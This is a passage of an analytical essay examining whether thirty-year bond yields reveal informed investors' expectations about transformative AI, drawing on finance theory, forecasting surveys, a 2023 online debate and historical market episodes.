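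The record is less one-sided in other surveys. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual result of 40.7%. Most of the other medians were also fairly close, although forecasters underestimated progress on the cybersecurity test Cybench by 20 percentage points. Company leaders have reasons to be optimistic whatever they know, because they need to raise money, so their forecasts were bound to look good when progress was fast.

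Still, Todd's ranking matters for Christiano's argument because superforecasters, who have the best general record, did worse than AI experts. Investors who entrust their money to people with good records in other subjects may be choosing people who underestimate AI, which makes it more plausible that well-funded investors could share a mistaken consensus.

The same record partly supports the consensus, because most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right. Bond yields depend on those effects, not on mathematics scores. AI experts have shown they know more about AI, but nobody has yet had a chance to show they know more about how AI will change long-run growth.

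### Surveys and market prices since 2007

A simple test is to compare what economists say about future interest rates with what bond prices imply. If informed investors set prices and disagreed with educated opinion, the two should sometimes diverge. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) makes this comparison for the natural rate, or r*, the real short-term interest rate that people expect once temporary disturbances have passed.

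The survey estimate comes from the Blue Chip panel of professional forecasters. It is the panel's forecast for the Federal Reserve's interest rate over a five-year period beginning about five years ahead, minus its forecast for inflation. The market estimates come from four models that use government bond prices to estimate the average real short-term rate investors expect over a similar period. The models remove the extra return investors demand for holding long-term bonds, and two also account for the fact that TIPS can be harder to sell.

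The estimates fell and rose together between 2007 and 2025. The survey estimate dropped by just over two percentage points before the pandemic and then regained one. The median market estimate fell by more than one point to a low in 2021, then rose by slightly more than one by the end of 2025. The long-run forecasts of Federal Reserve policymakers, available since 2012, also fell and then recovered, as did an estimate from a model of the wider economy.

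Christiano's view predicts this. A forecaster who asked a panel of economists about the natural rate would have seen much the same history as one who used the bond market. That history shows no sign that a well-informed minority pulled prices away from what economists expected.

But the same pattern could arise if informed investors did set prices. Professional forecasters can see bond yields and may revise their forecasts when yields move, so the survey could match the market because economists had learned from investors. The timing offers little support for this explanation, since the survey estimate reached its low in 2020 and the market median reached its low in 2021. However, this is weak evidence about which follows the other, because it comes from a single turning point during a pandemic.

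Some agreement between the estimates and surveys is also built in, because one of the four market models and the model of the wider economy use survey forecasts of interest rates and inflation as inputs. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the other three market models don't use surveys and still show a similar fall and rise.

A bigger problem is that for most of the period, experts had little reason to disagree with the consensus. Hardly any investor in 2012 had a view on AI that would have changed the price of a bond, and both informed investors and economists could have understood the demographic and other ordinary causes of the long decline. Even the recent rise may have little to do with AI, since in Christensen and Rudebusch's event study the market estimates fell around the release of new models.

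The comparison would probably have missed a moderate disagreement about AI. The four market estimates typically differ by about a percentage point and cover only the next five to ten years. An investor who expected transformative AI in 2045 would have had little reason to change their forecast for those years. Only a large group of wealthy investors who were confident that it would arrive by the early 2030s would have created a noticeable gap, and no such gap had appeared by the end of 2025.

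## How many traders set the price, and whether a minority can move it

If any informed minority holds a very different view of AI, it has had no visible effect on bond prices so far. One possible explanation is Christiano's second premise, that a huge number of traders set the price and each is a tiny part of the total. Whether this explanation works depends on how other traders react when a few informed investors start selling bonds. Traders who trust their own opinions buy as soon as bonds look slightly cheap, so the price barely falls. But if they suspect that the sellers know something, they stop buying, and very little selling can lower the price a lot.

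### Investors who keep their own opinions

Traders can bet on a yes-or-no question, such as whether transformative AI will arrive within thirty years, by buying one of two claims. One pays $1 if the answer is yes, and the other pays $1 if it is no. If the yes claim costs q, the no claim costs 1 − q, because buying both guarantees a payment of exactly $1.

An investor has wealth w and believes that the probability of yes is p. She has logarithmic utility, which means that every doubling of her wealth is worth the same to her (the case in which σ is 1 in the Ramsey rule). She chooses how much to own if the answer is yes, Y, and if it is no, N, so as to maximize

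p ln Y + (1 − p) ln N, where qY + (1 − q)N = w.

The solution is Y = pw/q and N = (1 − p)w/(1 − q). In other words, she spends a fraction p of her wealth on yes claims and the rest on no claims, whatever they cost. Winners collect only what losers pay, so investors' total wealth W is the same either way. Adding up Y over all investors must therefore give W, which leaves

q = Σ pᵢwᵢ / W.

The price is the average belief, weighted by wealth, and the number of traders doesn't appear in the formula. A thousand skeptics with $1 billion each have the same effect as one skeptic with $1 trillion. A large number of traders therefore weakens the informed investors' influence only if it means the informed investors own a small share of the wealth.

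If the holders of 2% of wealth believe the probability is 60% and everybody else believes it is 5%, the price is 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 5% = 6.1%. A believer who starts with $1,000 risks more than half of it, ending with $9,836 if the answer is yes and $426 if it is no. But the skeptics have so much more money that each needs to make only a small bet against the believers. A skeptic with $1,000 loses $180 if the answer is yes and gains $12 if it is no. For the price to reach 30%, the believers would have to own about 45% of all wealth.

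Bond prices average in the same way if investors have logarithmic utility. For each investor, there is a price the bond would have if everyone shared that investor's view, and the actual price is the average of these, weighted by wealth. By the shortcut, a belief of 5% adds 0.17 percentage points to the thirty-year yield and one of 6.1% adds 0.21, so the believers have raised the yield by 0.04 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from the bond market's ordinary movement.

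### Investors who learn from the price

Friedrich Hayek described a different kind of market in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. If a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a new use for the metal, the few people who know about it drive up the price, and manufacturers everywhere use less tin. Hardly any of those manufacturers know why tin has become scarce, and they don't need to.

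Hayek's manufacturers respond to the price without asking what caused it. Traders in a financial market have a reason to ask, because an unexplained price rise may mean that somebody else has good news. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models how much traders can infer from the price. The return on a risky asset in the model is θ + ε. Informed traders pay a cost c to learn θ, but nobody can predict ε. Uninformed traders see only the price, though they know from experience how prices relate to returns. The supply of the asset also varies at random, so when the price is high, uninformed traders can't be sure whether informed traders have had good news or the asset is scarce.

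The equilibrium price rises and falls with

θ − (as²/λ)(x − x̄),

where λ is the fraction of traders who are informed, a is their aversion to risk, s² is the variance of ε, and x is the supply, with average x̄. The second term is noise, and it grows as the informed fraction shrinks. To take invented numbers, suppose the price captures 99% of the variation in θ when half of all traders are informed. With a tenth informed it captures 80%, and with 2% informed only 14%. But if supply varied a tenth as much, the same 2% would be enough for the price to capture 94%. The uninformed majority doesn't stand in the way here, since its members follow the informed traders as far as they can make out what those traders are doing. Noise is the obstacle.

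Without noise, the price would reveal θ completely, and nobody would pay for information they could get free from the price. But if nobody paid, the price would contain no information, and someone could profit by paying for it. Grossman and Stiglitz conclude that prices cannot be fully revealing when information is costly, because they have to be wrong by enough to reward the people who correct them.

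Their equations also give the share of the variation in θ that the price reveals once traders have decided whether to pay:

1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n,

where n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε, or how much of the return is knowable compared with how much is luck. The amount of noise has dropped out. More noise makes information more profitable, so more traders buy it, until the price is as informative as before. This is bad news for anyone who thinks that a crowd of ignorant traders must spoil a price.

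The formula gives less reason to expect bond prices to reveal expert views about AI. If ac is 0.01 and the knowable part of the return varies as much as the luck (n = 1), the price reveals 98% of what informed traders know. If n is 0.05, it reveals 60%, and if n is 0.02, no trader bothers to become informed. For AI and bonds, n could be low, because even perfect knowledge of where AI is heading might explain very little of a thirty-year bond's return over the next year, compared with inflation, government borrowing and central bank decisions.

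Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey extended this reasoning in 1982 with the no-trade theorem. Suppose that traders start with the same beliefs about how the world works and have already made every trade they wanted for other reasons, and that some of them then receive private information. If everybody is rational, and everybody knows it, no trade follows. Anyone who gets an attractive offer asks what the other side knows, and there is no price at which both expect to gain. The price can still change, because traders revise their beliefs when they see what others offer. In principle, an informed investor with very little money could move the price of every government bond, if the others recognized that her offers reflected what she knew.

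Both results assume that people treat a difference of opinion as a difference in information. Grossman and Stiglitz's uninformed traders have observed prices and returns many times, so they know how much to infer from a high price, but nobody has observed an economy go through transformative AI. A trader who has read the arguments about AI and found them silly won't conclude from a fall in bond prices that the sellers were right.

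### The 2023 exchange

Much of the argument under the post by Chow and colleagues was, in effect, about which of these markets the bond market resembles. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, started it by proposing a simpler and stronger claim than the post's. Shah wrote that most people do not expect AGI within thirty years, and that anyone who does is disagreeing with a very large part of humanity. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.) Shah argued that low interest rates follow from that disagreement, so somebody who already knew the belief was contrarian, including among the rich and influential, should not change their mind at all on learning that interest rates do not reflect it. Shah felt comfortable disagreeing with most people because the arguments seemed solid and the people who worried about AGI had thought about it for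 longer.

Halperin objected strongly to treating bond prices as one more sign that belief in AGI is unusual, remarking that prices are not a democracy. On this view, market efficiency has nothing to do with consensus, and a price can reflect knowledge that only a handful of people have.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the economic effects of advanced AI, agreed with Shah. He argued that even if investors with $1 trillion expected AGI soon and put all of it into AI-related shares, they could buy only a small fraction of those industries at current prices. If prices rose far above that level, a larger pool of investors would sell, offsetting the believers' buying. Shulman doubted that believers held as much as $1 trillion, and noted that financial analysts almost never discussed AGI, even to dismiss it.

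The averaging formula gives a rough estimate of how far a minority can move the price. Another commenter put the world's total wealth at about $460 trillion, so $1 trillion is about 0.2% of it. If the holders of that $1 trillion believed the probability was 60% and everyone else believed it was 5%, the probability implied by the price would be 5.1%. If the total were only the $17 trillion of privately held US government debt, the implied probability would be 8.2%, and even that would add only about a tenth of a percentage point to the thirty-year yield.

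Halperin replied that by the same reasoning no price could ever respond to anything. Prices can change without much trading, as the no-trade theorem illustrates. Shulman answered that nobody was disputing the theorem, but that investors who did not believe in AGI would sell AI shares as believers drove up the price.

Shah then asked Halperin to describe a possible world in which market prices indicate that AGI is coming even though nearly all hedge fund managers, bankers and billionaires reject the idea that it will arrive within thirty years. Shah also asked what would stop these skeptics, who have more money, from trading the price back down.

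Only doubt about their own judgment could stop them. An investor who takes her beliefs from the price sees no reason to bet either way, so she drops out of the average. The price is therefore the wealth-weighted average belief of the investors who have opinions of their own. Suppose again that believers who put the probability at 60% hold 2% of wealth. If skeptics who put it at 5% hold another 8%, and the owners of the remaining 90% have no view, the price is (2 × 60% + 8 × 5%)/10, or 16%. If the skeptics hold only 1% and everyone else has no view, the price is 42%. If the skeptics hold all of the other 98%, it is back to 6.1%.

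Halperin's account works when most investors have never thought about an idea, and Shah's works when they have considered it and rejected it. Chow and colleagues use both accounts in the same post. They describe prices as roughly a wealth-weighted average to show that inequality would not undermine their argument. They then rely on astute investors who will not pass up billions of dollars in profit to show that prices are informative.

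### A prediction market with a visible minority

Researchers usually can't tell which traders made a price accurate, because they can't observe what each trader knew. In *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets*, Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues (2022) instead used trading behaviour to identify who was probably informed. They studied a prediction market that ran for a year and a half, covered subjects from geopolitics to epidemics, and paid participants about £70,000 in all. An informed trader who pushes a price to 70% and later finds it at 50% should push it back up, so they picked out the traders who did this in a given market and checked whether those traders' trades improved the forecasts.

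After these traders traded, prices better distinguished events that later happened from those that didn't, and their larger trades helped more. The other traders' larger trades made prices worse, as random trades would. The same pattern appeared in data from four earlier studies in which scientists bet on whether published experiments would replicate. This is strong evidence that a minority can supply the information in a price, and that accuracy doesn't require averaging many independent guesses.

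The market's design made it easy for that minority to move prices, however. Participants traded with a computer program that set prices by a formula, and each started with 1,000 points. Moving a price from 50% to 90% would have taken about 240 points, or roughly a quarter of a trader's starting balance. Nobody could move the price of a government bond that much with a quarter of their savings. Traders who were informed about one subject were also not necessarily informed about others. The trader who showed the telltale habit in the most markets did so in 64, but not in 42 others.

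### Four cases

A famous example of share prices revealing a secret comes from Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US military. According to Chow and colleagues, he noticed that lithium shares had soared after hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, while shares in producers of other metals the bomb might have contained had not. He inferred that the bomb contained lithium and circulated a paper saying so, which RAND's leadership suppressed because he was right.

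Chow and colleagues say that shares in the Lithium Corporation of America rose 461%, but that was the return for the whole of 1954. Joseph Newhard's 2014 event study found that they rose 48% in the three weeks after the Castle Bravo test of March 1 and finished the month up 28%. Even that is remarkable, given that the information was secret. But the company was small, so a few buyers could have moved its shares without traders learning from one another. People in the lithium business may also have known that the government was buying lithium.

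The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on the morning of January 28, 1986. In a 2003 study, Michael Maloney and Harold Mulherin tracked the share prices of the shuttle's four main contractors through that day. All four fell, but Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, closed down about 12%, compared with roughly 3% for the others. In June, a presidential commission reported that a seal in a Thiokol booster had failed. A random guess among the four companies would have been right a quarter of the time, but the size of the gap makes luck less plausible.

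Maloney and Mulherin found that much of the fall in Thiokol's price occurred while the exchange had halted trading in the shares, and that nobody seems to have made large profits. The price therefore fell because potential buyers lowered their bids, not because a rich minority forced it down by selling. The buyers may have learned something from the flood of sell orders for Thiokol and not for the other contractors. Of the four cases, this is the best evidence for Halperin's view that prices can move without much money being traded.

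Critics of the efficient market hypothesis point to February 2020. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, reached a record high on February 19 and then lost about a third of its value in under five weeks. One commenter on the post recalled reading a warning about the new coronavirus on the Effective Altruism Forum on January 26 and discussing with housemates on February 6 what to stock up on. An investor who saw even a 30% chance of a pandemic that would cut share prices by a third should have valued the index about 10% lower.

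Others in the thread thought the market had done reasonably well. Shares started falling on February 20, about three weeks before general alarm. The next day was the first on which at least three countries besides China each reported ten or more new cases. The people who worried early had not been very sure, either. In a mid-January forecasting contest among like-minded people, only one participant thought it more likely than not that the virus would kill 10,000 people. Somebody who bought the index on February 20 was also up about 20% three years later, so it isn't clear that the price was too high for a patient investor. Still, the episode shows that for several weeks the index did not fall, even though a minority had good reason to expect turbulence and some of them bet on it and made a lot of money.

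Prediction markets failed more clearly in the 2020 US presidential election. Before the vote, their prices implied a much better chance for Donald Trump than the main statistical models did. An essay on HackerNoon, a technology site, blames the rules of most such markets, which made it hard to bet more than a small amount, so even a skilled professional could do little to correct a wrong price. Trump's defeat doesn't prove that the price was wrong, since a candidate with a 40% chance usually loses. The prices after the vote are harder to defend, because at one point a contract on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX implied a 14% chance that Trump would be president on February 1, 2021, by which time the winner would have taken office.

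Shulman made money on that mispricing and cited it to Halperin as an example of partisan money outweighing informed investors. Halperin objected that the political markets capped bets and were tiny compared with the government debt market. Shulman replied that the same error had appeared on cryptocurrency markets without caps, where some people won hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, though the difficulty of setting up an account quickly probably kept large institutions away. In the averaging model, if most bettors thought Trump's chance was 1% and a committed group thought it was 60%, the group needed only 22% of the money to produce a price of 14%.

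### What separates the successes from the failures

| Case | What traders had to judge | Time until the answer | Market | Did the price reflect what the informed knew? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium, 1954 | Which metal the bomb contained | Unclear, because of secrecy | One small company | Yes, within weeks |
| Challenger, 1986 | Whose part had failed | Under five months | One company out of four | Yes, within a day |
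| Shares, February 2020 | How far a virus would spread, and the effect on profits | Weeks | All large US companies | Late, or only in part |
| US election, after the vote | Whether the loser could stay in office | Under three months | Small, often with caps on bets | No |
| Thirty-year bonds | Whether AI will transform growth or end humanity | Decades | Trillions of dollars | In dispute |

Both successes concern a single firm, which helps informed traders because they need little money to move the price. Few other things are moving it at the same time, so others can easily interpret a sudden change. If Thiokol falls four times as far as the other contractors on the day of an accident, the likely reason is obvious, whereas a 2% fall in the whole market could have dozens of causes.

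Quick resolution was not enough to ensure that informed investors corrected prices, since the pandemic and the election were both settled within months. It may still be necessary, but we can't tell from this comparison, which includes no slow cases. A small market isn't enough either, because informed investors must also be able to get their money in. The election markets were by far the smallest relative to the money that could have corrected them.

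Prices seem to reflect hard facts better than judgments, but the election complicates this too. Whether a defeated president would remain in office was close to a question of fact by December 2020, and the price was still wrong. The people on the wrong side had strong opinions and did not treat the price as evidence against them. Hardly any investor in 1954 firmly believed that hydrogen bombs do not contain lithium. Prices may reflect hard facts about single firms well largely because most traders know that they don't know those facts, and so are ready to follow somebody who seems to.

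Four cases can only suggest this. Economists chose the first two because the market got them right, and skeptics chose the others because it got them wrong, so the cases don't show how often either happens. A fifth case suggests the same thing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher who argued against the post, recalled that some traders foresaw the 2008 financial crisis and made fortunes, but could not bet enough money to move the broader market beforehand. That market was huge, the question was a matter of judgment, and many investors were confident that house prices would hold up.

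### Bond investors and AI

The market for thirty-year government bonds has none of the features that helped the lithium and Challenger traders. It is vast, the question is a matter of judgment, and a fall in price has many possible explanations. If people who expect transformative AI sold enough bonds to raise the yield by a quarter of a percentage point, other investors would probably attribute the increase to government deficits or fear of inflation. Even investors willing to learn from the price might therefore learn nothing about AI.

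Some of the usual reasons for doubting that a minority can move the price are weaker than they look. Several commenters pointed out that banks and pension funds hold government bonds partly because regulations push them to. But an institution that holds the same amount whatever the price does not buy when believers sell, so it does not limit their effect on the price. That effect is limited by investors who watch the price, have their own view of long-run growth, and are ready to buy when yields rise above what that view implies.

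More such investors have thought about AI now than at the time of the exchange. In January 2023 a commenter who traded interest rates for a large hedge fund reported that nobody in that market talked about AI causing a huge increase in growth. Another commenter concluded that the price could not reflect a rejection of transformative AI, because the traders who set it had never considered its probability. By 2026 economists at the Federal Reserve were testing whether AI news explained the rise in real rates, and it was no longer accurate to describe professional investors as unaware of the issue.

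It isn't obvious that the price becomes more informative as more investors hear the case for transformative AI. Investors who had never considered it might have followed a clear signal from somebody who had. Many have now heard the case and decided that growth will stay close to normal, as did most of the economists and even most of the AI experts in Karger and colleagues' survey. They are now firm skeptics whose views count in the average. Believers can move the price against these skeptics only if believers' share of the wealth grows, which requires their bets to pay off while there is still time to reinvest the winnings.

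## Long horizons without feedback

Economists have long argued that wealth does flow to people with better beliefs, and that this makes markets accurate. In 1950 Armen Alchian, the economist who noticed the lithium shares, argued that an economy selects firms by the profits they actually make, whether by skill or luck. Milton Friedman made a similar argument in 1953 to defend the assumption that firms maximize profits. In 1964 Paul Cootner applied the reasoning to investors, arguing that if some traders consistently forecast share prices better than others, they will grow richer, their forecasts will carry more weight, and prices will move closer to the truth. In *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), Blume and Easley trace the history of this argument, known as the market selection hypothesis, and ask when it is correct.

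Selection works without anybody recognizing talent, as long as bets settle often enough to move wealth from people who are wrong to people who are right. Christiano's first premise is that bets on thirty-year debt don't settle often enough to do this.

### How fast wealth moves

Suppose a coin lands heads 55% of the time. One woman knows this and owns 1% of all wealth. Everyone else thinks the coin is fair. They all have logarithmic utility and bet on every toss, so the price is again the wealth-weighted average belief. Each bettor's wealth is multiplied by the probability she gave to the actual result, divided by the price of a claim on that result. The price cancels out when we compare two bettors. The woman's wealth relative to everyone else's therefore rises by a factor of 0.55/0.50 = 1.1 after heads and falls by a factor of 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 after tails. The logarithm of this ratio grows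 on average by

0.55 ln 1.1 + 0.45 ln 0.9 ≈ 0.005

per bet. To own half of all wealth she has to raise the ratio from 1/99 to 1, and ln 99 is about 4.6, so she needs about 920 bets. That takes under four years if she bets every trading day, and more than nine centuries if she bets once a year. If each bet takes thirty years to settle, it takes over 27,000 years.

Her progress is also erratic. After thirty tosses she still has more than a one-in-three chance of owning a smaller share than she started with. In practice a good investor gains influence mostly by managing other people's money, but her clients would have to watch about 400 tosses before her expected 55% success rate was two standard deviations better than guessing. A fund manager who makes thirty-year bets will see only one or two of them settle in a career.

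When the disagreement is larger, a minority that is right needs fewer bets to reach half of all wealth. In the earlier case, the holders of 2% of wealth put a probability at 60% and everyone else puts it at 5%. If the minority is right about the odds, its average gain is 1.14 per bet instead of 0.005, and it reaches half after three or four bets. However, transformative AI arrives only once, so the minority would need several independent questions on which it was equally right and the majority equally wrong. At thirty years each, these would take about a century to settle.

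Investors could instead bet on economic growth every year. The median AI expert and the median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey differ by half a percentage point on growth in the late 2040s. If the experts are right, and growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of two points, their wealth relative to the economists' would grow by an average of about 3% a year (0.5²/(2 × 2²)). At that rate, they would take about 150 years to go from 1% of wealth to half. They also couldn't start gaining yet, because the two groups agree about growth through 2029.

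Full economic models lead to a similar conclusion. In *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008), Hongjun Yan describes an economy in which some investors are wrong about its average growth rate. If all investors have the same preferences, those with wrong beliefs cannot survive indefinitely, but Yan's calibrations show that this selection is "excessively slow".

An investor who understands AI can also make bets that resolve sooner, for example on the shares of AI companies. Those bets give feedback, but the resulting wealth is a poor guide to who is right about the distant future. In *The Dynamics of Leverage and the Belief Distribution of Wealth*, Datta and Sethi (2023) model lenders who disagree about whether borrowers will repay. Wealth shifts toward the optimists as long as loans are repaid in full, and toward the pessimists after widespread default. A run of good years for AI would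 similarly enrich people who believe in explosive growth, whether or not it comes.

### When better beliefs do not win

Even with unlimited time, selection works only under certain conditions. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2000 that, among equally patient traders, only those with correct expectations survive in the long run. The proof assumes that some traders have correct expectations and that markets are complete, meaning people can trade claims on every possible future event. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley generalized the result to any complete-markets economy whose total output stays within fixed bounds.

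This holds in the coin example because a trader who thinks the coin is fair is certain that half of an endless series of tosses will be heads. They are willing to sell all their claims to wealth in a world where 55% are heads, since they are sure that world is impossible. A trader who knows the true odds buys those claims for almost nothing and ends up with all the wealth.

Investors betting on transformative AI do not meet these conditions, because an economy that might grow by 30% a year is not bounded. In a growing economy, an investor's survival also depends on risk aversion, and Yan finds that if preferences differ even slightly, an investor who is persistently and badly wrong can come to dominate the market. One reason is σ in the Ramsey rule, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. When the economy is growing, people with a high σ save less,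 so worse forecasters who save more can gain a larger share of wealth.

Markets are also far from complete. Nobody can buy a large quantity of claims that pay if transformative AI arrives by 2050, so investors must express their views through bonds, shares and similar assets. In an example from Blume and Easley, some traders are too optimistic about an asset and bid up its price. Investors with correct beliefs see that saving now earns a poor return, so they spend more, save less and eventually vanish from the market. Something similar could happen to people who are right about AI. If they follow Chow and colleagues' suggestion to borrow cheaply and spend the money now, they will own less and have less influence on prices each year that transformative AI doesn't arrive.

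Cogley, Sargent and Tsyrennikov (2013), in *Wealth Dynamics in a Bond Economy with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, study an economy that is even closer to the dispute, because its members can trade only a risk-free bond. One group knows how incomes behave and the other is still learning. The learners would lose wealth to the better-informed group if markets were complete, but with only the bond they accumulate wealth and the better-informed group ends up at its debt limit. This is an extreme case, since real investors can also trade shares, futures and options, but it shows that knowing more does not guarantee growing richer in a bond market.

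Christiano's contrast with markets that do give feedback also needs qualification, because frequent feedback helps good judgment gain influence over prices but doesn't ensure that it will. Day traders find out within hours whether they were right, yet *Learning fast or slow*, which uses complete data for the Taiwan market, finds that they lost money as a group, after fees, in each of fifteen years. Some of them learn and quit, but new ones can take their place with money they earned elsewhere. Markets in general also receive new money every year from wages and pension contributions, and most of it does not go to whoever forecast best.

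### Guessing what the next buyer will think

Investors in thirty-year bonds can sell next month and learn from the change in price whether the trade worked. But this feedback reflects what other investors are willing to pay, which may have little to do with growth in 2050. In 1936 John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the winner is the reader whose picks come closest to the average preferences of all the competitors. A sensible competitor ignores her own taste and tries to guess what the others will guess.

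Allen, Morris and Shin (2006), in *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*, turned this comparison into a model in which every trader is rational. In a simplified version with invented numbers, public information suggests that an asset will pay $100, but the asset will actually pay $60. Each trader also has a private estimate. These estimates average $60, and each is as reliable as the public information.

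1. A trader's best guess of the payoff is halfway between $100 and her private estimate. The errors in the private estimates cancel out across traders, so the average guess is $80. Leaving aside compensation for risk, that is the price in the last round of trading before the payoff.
2. Traders one round earlier will sell before the payoff, so they care about the next price. They know it will be halfway between $100 and the true value. They don't know the true value, and their average guess of it is $80, so they expect a price halfway between $100 and $80 and pay $90.
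3. Traders in the round before that expect $90 to be $95 by the same reasoning, because their own uncertainty pulls their guess halfway back to $100 again.

With ten rounds to go, the price is within four cents of $100, although the average trader believes the asset is worth $80. In general, if traders give their private information a weight of w and there are k rounds left, the price is

(1 − wᵏ) × public estimate + wᵏ × true value.

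Private information fades with each round because a trader can't be sure that others have it, but everyone knows that everyone has seen the public information.

In the full model, each generation of traders buys when young and sells to the next generation when old. Traders also learn from past prices, but random changes in supply stop those prices from revealing everything. Allen and colleagues prove that, until the last round, the price is on average further from the true value than the traders' average opinion is, and that it drifts toward the true value in small steps. The simple formula is the limiting case in which traders are so averse to risk that prices carry no information. At the other extreme, when traders don't mind risk or have nearly perfect private information, the price reveals the true value.

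This is the closest formal version of Christiano's claim that bond prices reflect consensus. It works even if traders are rational, and it explains how a price can fail to reflect something that many investors privately believe. It goes further than Christiano, since the price lags behind average opinion instead of matching it. If investors were becoming more worried about AI, a survey of their views would show it sooner than bond prices would.

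The result depends on traders who sell before the payoff. Allen and colleagues also solve a two-round version in which the same traders stay until the end. In this version, when supply is very noisy, the average price is the same in both rounds and the extra pull toward public information disappears. If only some traders have to sell early, the outcome lies in between. Allen and colleagues argue that real investors often have short horizons, because professionals manage other people's money and savers want to spend some of it in the meantime. They also cite other economists' simulations, in which the difference between short-lived and long-lived traders may not be very large.

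The model fits the AI dispute less well in other respects. All its traders have equally good private information, so it contains no informed minority. As in the no-trade theorem, they disagree only because they have seen different things. But most of the evidence about AI is public, and people disagree about what it implies for growth. Public information also doesn't always favor the status quo. When an AI system solves a famous mathematical problem, everybody sees the news and knows that others have seen it, so the model implies that prices should overweight it. If bond yields barely respond, investors are more likely to doubt that the news matters much for growth or interest rates than to be hiding their worries from one another.

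### Do shares depend on the distant future too?

Halperin replied to Christiano's point about feedback by pointing out that a share has no final payment date and that most of its value comes from profits far in the future. If the market can't price cash that arrives in thirty years, he wrote, it can't price anything. He cited the finance economist Ralph Koijen for the estimate that the next ten years of dividends account for only about 20% of the stock market's value.

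Christiano thought the figure looked misleading because companies also return cash by buying back their own shares. If payouts grow steadily, a market that pays out a fraction y of its value each year gets 1 − (1 − y)ⁿ of that value from the next n years. Dividends alone are about 2% a year, so the next ten years account for 18% of the value. Buybacks raise the payout to about 5%, so the next ten years account for 40% and the next fourteen for about half. Christiano gave the example of a company that earned all its money in the next five years and spent it on buybacks. Its share price would depend on those five years and hardly at all on long-term interest rates. He conceded that this did not affect Halperin's point much, since ten or twenty years is practically as hard to foresee as thirty or sixty.

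His better answer was that the relative prices of shares can be right while their general level is wrong. Suppose one company will pay $5 a year forever and another $4. If the correct interest rate for valuing them is 5%, the shares should cost $100 and $80. If everyone mistakenly uses 4%, they cost $125 and $100. Both are 25% too expensive, but the first still costs 1.25 times as much as the second. An investor who spots an error about either company's profits can buy one share, sell the other short, and find out within a year or so whether the bet was right. That trade doesn't work for the error in the interest rate, and an investor who spots it may wait decades for everyone else to notice.

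Halperin is right that the level of the stock market depends on judgments about the distant future, but a market that gets those judgments wrong could still price companies well relative to one another. His argument does make Christiano's position harder to defend, because anyone who dismisses thirty-year bond prices for lack of feedback should be almost as skeptical about the general level of share prices.

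Selection should also work faster on relative prices. In *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy*, Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden (2013) find that investors lose much more from their errors when they can choose among many assets than earlier studies of a single asset had suggested. In their calibration, an investor who misjudges expected returns by 20% loses almost 95% of their wealth in about 25 years. That is much shorter than the centuries in the coin example, but still longer than most careers in finance.

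### How far ahead prices can see

The best evidence on horizons comes from a study of S&P 500 companies from 1960 to 2014 by Bai, Philippon and Savov (2016). *Have financial markets become more informative?* tested, for each year, how well differences in share prices, relative to company size, predicted differences in earnings one, three and five years later, after allowing for current earnings and industry. Prices added more information at the longer horizons. They add little at one year because current earnings already predict next year's earnings well, but over longer periods they capture differences in how fast companies will grow.

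Prices also became better at this between 1960 and 2010. Bai and colleagues' measure of the information in prices rose by 60% at three years and 80% at five, but only modestly at one year. The improvement was concentrated in companies with more professional investors, more trading, or options on their shares, which make leverage and short selling easier. It was also larger for growth companies, whose value depends more on what they have not yet done. This counts against a simple version of Christiano's premise in which prices get worse as the horizon gets longer.

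Other research is less encouraging about long horizons. Olivier Dessaint, Thierry Foucault and Laurent Frésard found that cheap data about the near future can make share analysts' long-term forecasts worse, because analysts shift their attention to what has become easier to predict. *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Financial Markets More Informative?*, a summary of research at the French business school HEC, adds that long-term forecasting takes human judgment about companies' strategies and inventions. Investors with better data and software could therefore make prices more accurate about next year but less accurate about the next decade.

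Neither study covers horizons longer than a few years. Bai and colleagues also compare companies with one another, so their results would look the same if every share were 25% too expensive because investors had misjudged long-run growth. The results support Christiano's view of relative prices, but they can't show whether the general level of share prices is right.

A similar test of thirty-year real yields would need many thirty-year periods, and there are hardly any. The US government first sold thirty-year TIPS in 1998, so none will mature until 2028.

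## Capital tied up for years and limits on leverage

The owner of a thirty-year US government bond can sell it on any working day, and an investor who has bet against it can close the bet just as quickly. Few markets let investors hold such large positions with so little of their own money. Christiano's third and fourth premises are therefore wrong if taken literally, because a bet against long-term bonds does not lock up capital "forever" and the market allows plenty of leverage. But investors may still have to keep the bet open for years to make any money, and it may be foolish to borrow heavily for it.

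### Selling TIPS short

Suppose an investor with $1 million expects thirty-year real yields to rise from 3% to 6% over the next ten years, as other people come to believe in transformative AI. She borrows $1 million of long-dated TIPS and sells them short. With a duration of 20, as in the example from Chow and colleagues, a rise of three percentage points earns her 60% of the position. If yields rise steadily and she keeps the position at $1 million, she gains about 6% a year.

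She also has to pay to keep the position open. Until she returns the bonds, she owes their owner the payments they make, which for TIPS include both interest and the inflation adjustment. She pays a fee to borrow them but earns interest on the cash from the sale. If the bonds yield 3% above inflation, inflation is 2.5%, the fee is 0.5% and cash earns 4.5%, the position costs her 1.5% a year and her expected gain falls to 4.5%. These figures are invented, and the cost changes with inflation and short-term interest rates.

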